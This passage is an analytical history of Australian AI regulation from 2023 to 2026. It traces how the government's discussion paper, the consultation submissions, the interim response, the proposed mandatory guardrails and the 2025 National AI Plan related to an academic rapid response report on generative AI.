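Australia had no AI statute in 2023. The report described voluntary standards and a set of technology-neutral laws, which apply to conduct regardless of the tool used. A bank that refuses a loan because of an applicant's race breaks the law even if it used a model to make the decision. Laws like this don't go out of date when a new kind of model appears, and they don't require Parliament to define AI.

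Australia had no general duty to assess the risks of an AI system before using it. New South Wales had required this of its own agencies since 2022, but most organisations in the country could start using a system and wait for complaints. Anyone harmed then has to find out that AI was involved and prove what went wrong inside a system that even its owner may not understand. When harm is spread thinly over many people, there may never be a complaint.

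The report ended with five areas for ongoing attention. Because the format ruled out recommendations, it didn't say which agency should act on each one, or by when. A minister could accept the whole list without changing anything, and one who already wanted new laws could cite it as evidence that experts thought more needed to be done.

The Australian Academy of the Humanities, which helped write the report, published four takeaways from it. Two correspond to the report's technical risks and its contextual and social risks. The other two are about the importance of the humanities, and none of the four headings is about systemic economic risk.

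## The consultation and what followed, June 2023 to October 2026

The government had the rapid response report for almost ten weeks before publishing it on 1 June 2023. On the same day it released a discussion paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), and opened a public consultation. Husic's media release that day, *Safe and responsible AI*, presented the discussion paper as the policy document and the report as "a scientific basis for discussions about the way forward". That phrase comes from the body of the release. In the remarks attributed to him, Husic talked about superbugs, online fraud and the need for safeguards, and didn't mention the report.

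### What the discussion paper proposed

In its 42-page paper, the department surveyed Australian law, compared other countries' approaches and asked the public 20 questions, which Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* reproduces in full. The questions begin with definitions, then cover gaps in the law, transparency and possible bans. The last seven are about a risk-based approach.

Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023) lists privacy, consumer, competition, copyright, discrimination and criminal law among the areas the legal survey covered. One of its examples was Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had breached Australian privacy law by scraping people's biometric data from the internet. Mellis and Thomas's *An AI balancing act* (2023) highlights that the department also wanted Australian rules to fit with those of other countries, because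 Australia is a "relatively small open economy".

The draft framework had three levels of risk. This summary follows Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023):

| Level | Impact | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, shopping recommendations | Basic self-assessment, user training, internal monitoring |
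| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Credit checks, generative AI in education and employment | Full self-assessment, meaningful human involvement, frequent monitoring |
| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | The strictest duties, including external audits |

These levels applied to uses of AI, such as a school's chatbot. The underlying model had no level of its own, because the same model could also draft a shopping list or screen job applicants. The department asked about this difficulty in question 19.

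### What the discussion paper took from the report

Several organisations linked the discussion paper to the report at the time. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote in *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023) that the discussion paper "builds upon" the report. Nickels (2023) used "builds on" in *ADM+S acknowledged for contribution to Commonwealth Governments’ discussion paper*, and ATSE used "draws on". ACOLA wrote more loosely that the report "informs the Government's thinking". The wording is so similar that some of these accounts may share a source, and three of the four come from organisations that worked on the report. Husic's release said that the discussion paper "builds on" Labor's "longstanding commitment to the safe and responsible use of ...".

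The report didn't start the policy work either. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had consulted on AI and automated decisions in March 2022, under the previous government, but never published the discussion paper it had planned. A ministerial brief released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) dates the government's consultation on AI regulation from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. At most, the report helped revive an existing project and gave generative AI a larger place in it.

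The wording of question 19 is better evidence of influence. The question is about how a risk-based approach might apply to "large language models (LLMs) or multimodal foundation models (MFMs)". "Multimodal foundation model" was an unusual term, and it had appeared in the NSTC's question and the report's title. Officials are unlikely to have chosen the same pair of terms, with the same abbreviations, independently.

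Respondents then argued about the term. Microsoft wanted more specific definitions for foundation models, according to HSF Kramer (2023), which reviewed a sample of the submissions that November. ADM+S, whose leaders had helped write the report, also asked the department to define "foundation model".

The shared examples are weaker evidence. Gizmodo Australia mentions hospitals that use AI to consolidate patient data and engineers who use it to optimise designs. Patient data is an obvious example of AI use in hospitals. The engineering example is a little less obvious, and the government used it again in a passage on AI's benefits in its January 2024 reply to the consultation. *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024) reports that the reply cites the rapid response report for those benefits, so the engineering example probably reached the discussion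 paper from the report too.

The department's international comparison also resembles the report's. It described Singapore and the United States as taking voluntary approaches, and the EU and Canada as pursuing regulation. But those positions were on the public record, and officials added developments that the academics couldn't have known about, such as the G7's agreement in May 2023 to cooperate on AI governance.

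### What came from elsewhere

HSF Kramer found that the central proposal, a risk-based approach, drew heavily on the EU's proposed AI Act and on Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sets rules for Canadian federal agencies. The Australian draft took four words from the Canadian directive, which ranks decisions by how reversible and lasting their effects are, from "reversible" and "brief" at the bottom to "irreversible" and "perpetual" at the top.

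The academics may have helped officials see the EU's approach as an option by describing it. But they had been asked for information rather than a design, and the department could read the EU's draft itself.

The discussion paper's examples of discrimination also have little to do with generative AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* quotes them: software that predicts reoffending, algorithms that favour students from higher-performing schools, and recruitment tools that favour men. All three problems were known well before ChatGPT. They fit the older project on automated decisions, which the department kept broad enough to include simple rules-based systems.

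### ATSE's submission

The department first set a deadline of 26 July and then accepted submissions until 4 August. ATSE's is dated the final day. In ATSE's *Submission to the Supporting Safe and Responsible AI practices Discussion Paper consultation* (2023), the academy called the three-level model "fundamentally the right approach" and made six recommendations. Three of them take up concerns from the report fairly directly:

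| ATSE's recommendation | Relation to the report |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep the rules consistent with the OECD's AI principles and adaptable to new technology | Goes beyond it |
| 2. Include systems still under development | Partly related: the report showed how developers can reduce harm before release |
| 3. Check risk ratings against real-world outcomes, using ethics experts and representatives of affected people | Goes beyond it |
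| 4. Require aggregate data on medium-risk systems, to detect systemic disadvantage | Takes up its concern about routine uses that reproduce inequality |
| 5. Count the risk from data inputs as well as from outputs | Takes up its concerns about privacy and biased data |
| 6. Apply Australian privacy and data security rules wherever the servers are | Takes up its concerns about privacy and dependence on foreign companies |

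The fourth recommendation is perhaps the most useful. A bank could defend each refusal its loan software makes and still refuse one group far more often than another with similar finances. That pattern would show up in the totals but not in any single file.

The fifth exposed a gap in the draft. If risk depends only on impact, a harmless-looking app that collects medical records could count as low risk. The sixth changed less, because the Clearview case had already shown that Australian privacy law can apply to a foreign company. Making such a company comply is harder, and a rule about servers doesn't give a regulator any more power to do that.

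In June ATSE's chief executive, Kylie Walker, had also stressed AI's use of power and water, and Indigenous data sovereignty. The report raised both concerns, but neither became a recommendation. ATSE also made no recommendation specifically about general-purpose models, which is odd because it had just helped to write a report on them.

### What the submissions said

The department received more than 500 submissions and published 448 of them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government’s interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation* reports that over a fifth of submissions came from individuals and that another 345 people attended a virtual town hall.

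The main split was over whether to pass new laws. Husic wrote in a newspaper article, which Nickels quotes, that most technology companies preferred to update existing laws, while consumer and human rights groups and members of the public wanted explicit AI laws. The companies stood to gain from lighter rules, but they also had a reasonable argument. A bank, for example, already has a financial regulator, and a second set of duties for the same loan decision could create confusion without protecting anyone. The argument is weaker where existing law provides no remedy, and ADM+S said this was true of some AI harms in Australia.

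Not every company fitted the pattern. OpenAI supported voluntary commitments for the time being but recommended registration and licensing for future foundation models.

In *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues (2023) gave the three levels only "qualified support". They argued that a company told to assess its own risks needs to face some consequence for doing so badly, and that the party that knows a system best may have reason to underrate its risk. They also objected to reversibility as a measure of harm. A government can restore a welfare payment that software wrongly stopped, but by then the recipient may have missed the rent and become homeless.

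The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation that works on responsible AI, went further and rejected the levels. It argued that they would fail to target the risks of particular applications, which existing regulators could handle better with guidance and updated laws. It also objected that the proposed approach didn't acknowledge or address the new public safety risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It wanted international standards and a government body with technical expertise to address these risks.

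The objection was largely right. The department did ask in Question 19 how a framework might apply to general-purpose models, but that is different from recognising that they could threaten public safety. After reading both government papers, Good Ancestors, a policy group, raised a similar concern in *Safe and Responsible AI* that the government might be disregarding existential and catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit.

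That criticism applies to the academics as well as the officials. Bell and colleagues mentioned existential risk without analysing it, so a department that relied on them for its science would have found little on the subject. But the department could have looked elsewhere, and by 1 June newspapers around the world had reported on the risk.

### The interim response

The Australian Government replied on 17 January 2024 with its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It accepted that current law did not sufficiently address the risks of frontier models, and that it needed to consider specific obligations for them. One of the response's guiding principles refers to "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI".

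The Gradient Institute had asked for roughly this, but it was not the only influence. In November 2023, Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at an international summit in Britain. The government said its conclusions drew on the summit, the submissions and its own internal work, and it linked the phrase about humanity to the declaration.

The reply also reported a "consensus" that a risk-based approach was appropriate, which overstated the agreement given the Gradient Institute's position. It did list the main objections, including that fixed categories miss context-specific risks and that self-assessment will underestimate risk.

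The government's categories of risk resemble those in the 2023 report. Bell and colleagues had used three: technical system risks, contextual and social risks, and systemic social and economic risks. The government used five: technical risks, unpredictability and opacity, contextual risks, systemic risks and unforeseen risks. Three of these have nearly the same names as the academics' categories and come in the same order. The risks came from submissions, but the government says it categorised them.

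The department may well have started from the report's scheme, but the category names are common in risk analysis and the contents differ. The report's "systemic" category included economic effects such as the concentration of resources in a few American companies. The government used the term mainly for highly capable frontier models and easily available generative AI, with harms at a new speed and scale. It also changed "contextual" to "domain-specific" when describing that category.

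Elsewhere, people who worked on the report had more influence than the report itself. The reply includes a diagram of the harms at each stage of an AI system's life, from collecting data to producing outputs. The academics' table of stages may have influenced the diagram, but the reply credits the ADM+S submission. Jean Burgess and Julian Thomas, two of the report's lead authors, contributed to that submission.

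Campbell's finding that the reply cites the report is the strongest evidence that officials used it after June 2023, but they cited it on the benefits of AI, which hardly anyone disputed. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australian Government’s interim AI response a sensible first step* welcomed the way the government had "built on the advice of the research sector", but that phrase could refer to the submissions at least as easily as to the report.

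### From mandatory guardrails to existing law

In its interim response, the government committed to consulting on mandatory guardrails, which are binding duties for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. In the meantime, officials would write a voluntary safety standard and set up a temporary group of expert advisers.

The standard and the Australian Government's proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, came out in September 2024. *Responsible use of AI* (Robinson and Dawson, 2024) describes ten proposed guardrails meant to prevent harm before people encounter an AI system. They included risk management, testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. The proposal also addressed the problem behind question 19 by covering advanced general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully foresee. The proposals paper stated that the consultations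 had shown the current regulatory system to be "not fit for purpose".

Fifteen months later the government decided to rely on that system. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* reports that the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 ruled out both a standalone AI Act and the mandatory guardrails. The government dropped them rather than deferring them. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), who had all worked on the ADM+S submission, called this "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*.

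The plan put much more weight on investment, and IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* contrasts it with the government's earlier, more safety-oriented strategy. Husic had left the portfolio in May 2025. A country trying to attract data centres and AI companies has an obvious reason to avoid rules that its competitors don't have, but neither the plan's emphasis on investment nor Husic's departure proves why the government changed its mind.

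The result is close to what most technology companies wanted in 2023. It also resembles half of the Gradient Institute's advice, which was to handle particular applications through existing law. The other half was to regulate frontier models, but the government has instead announced an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI and share information about its capabilities, risks and harms. That meets part of the request for technical expertise inside government, but monitoring alone doesn't require developers to change their models.

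Bello y Villarino and Fraser wrote in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* on 6 March 2026 that the government had also scrapped its own proposal for an expert advisory body. Bello y Villarino had taken part in the 2023 report, and both had contributed to the ADM+S submission, which urged the government to use the learned academies "more regularly".

The same month, the government replied to a Senate committee that in November 2024 had recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI. The government's commitment to restrict "nudify" tools shows that it now prefers to act on specific harms once they are clear. This approach leaves Australia without a general duty to assess an AI system before using it, a gap that Bell and colleagues described in 2023.

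By October 2026 the government was trying to attract the training of frontier AI models to Australia. A parliamentary committee has proposed conditions for such training, but they would be much narrower than the guardrails, because they wouldn't cover a model trained in California and used in a Sydney hospital.
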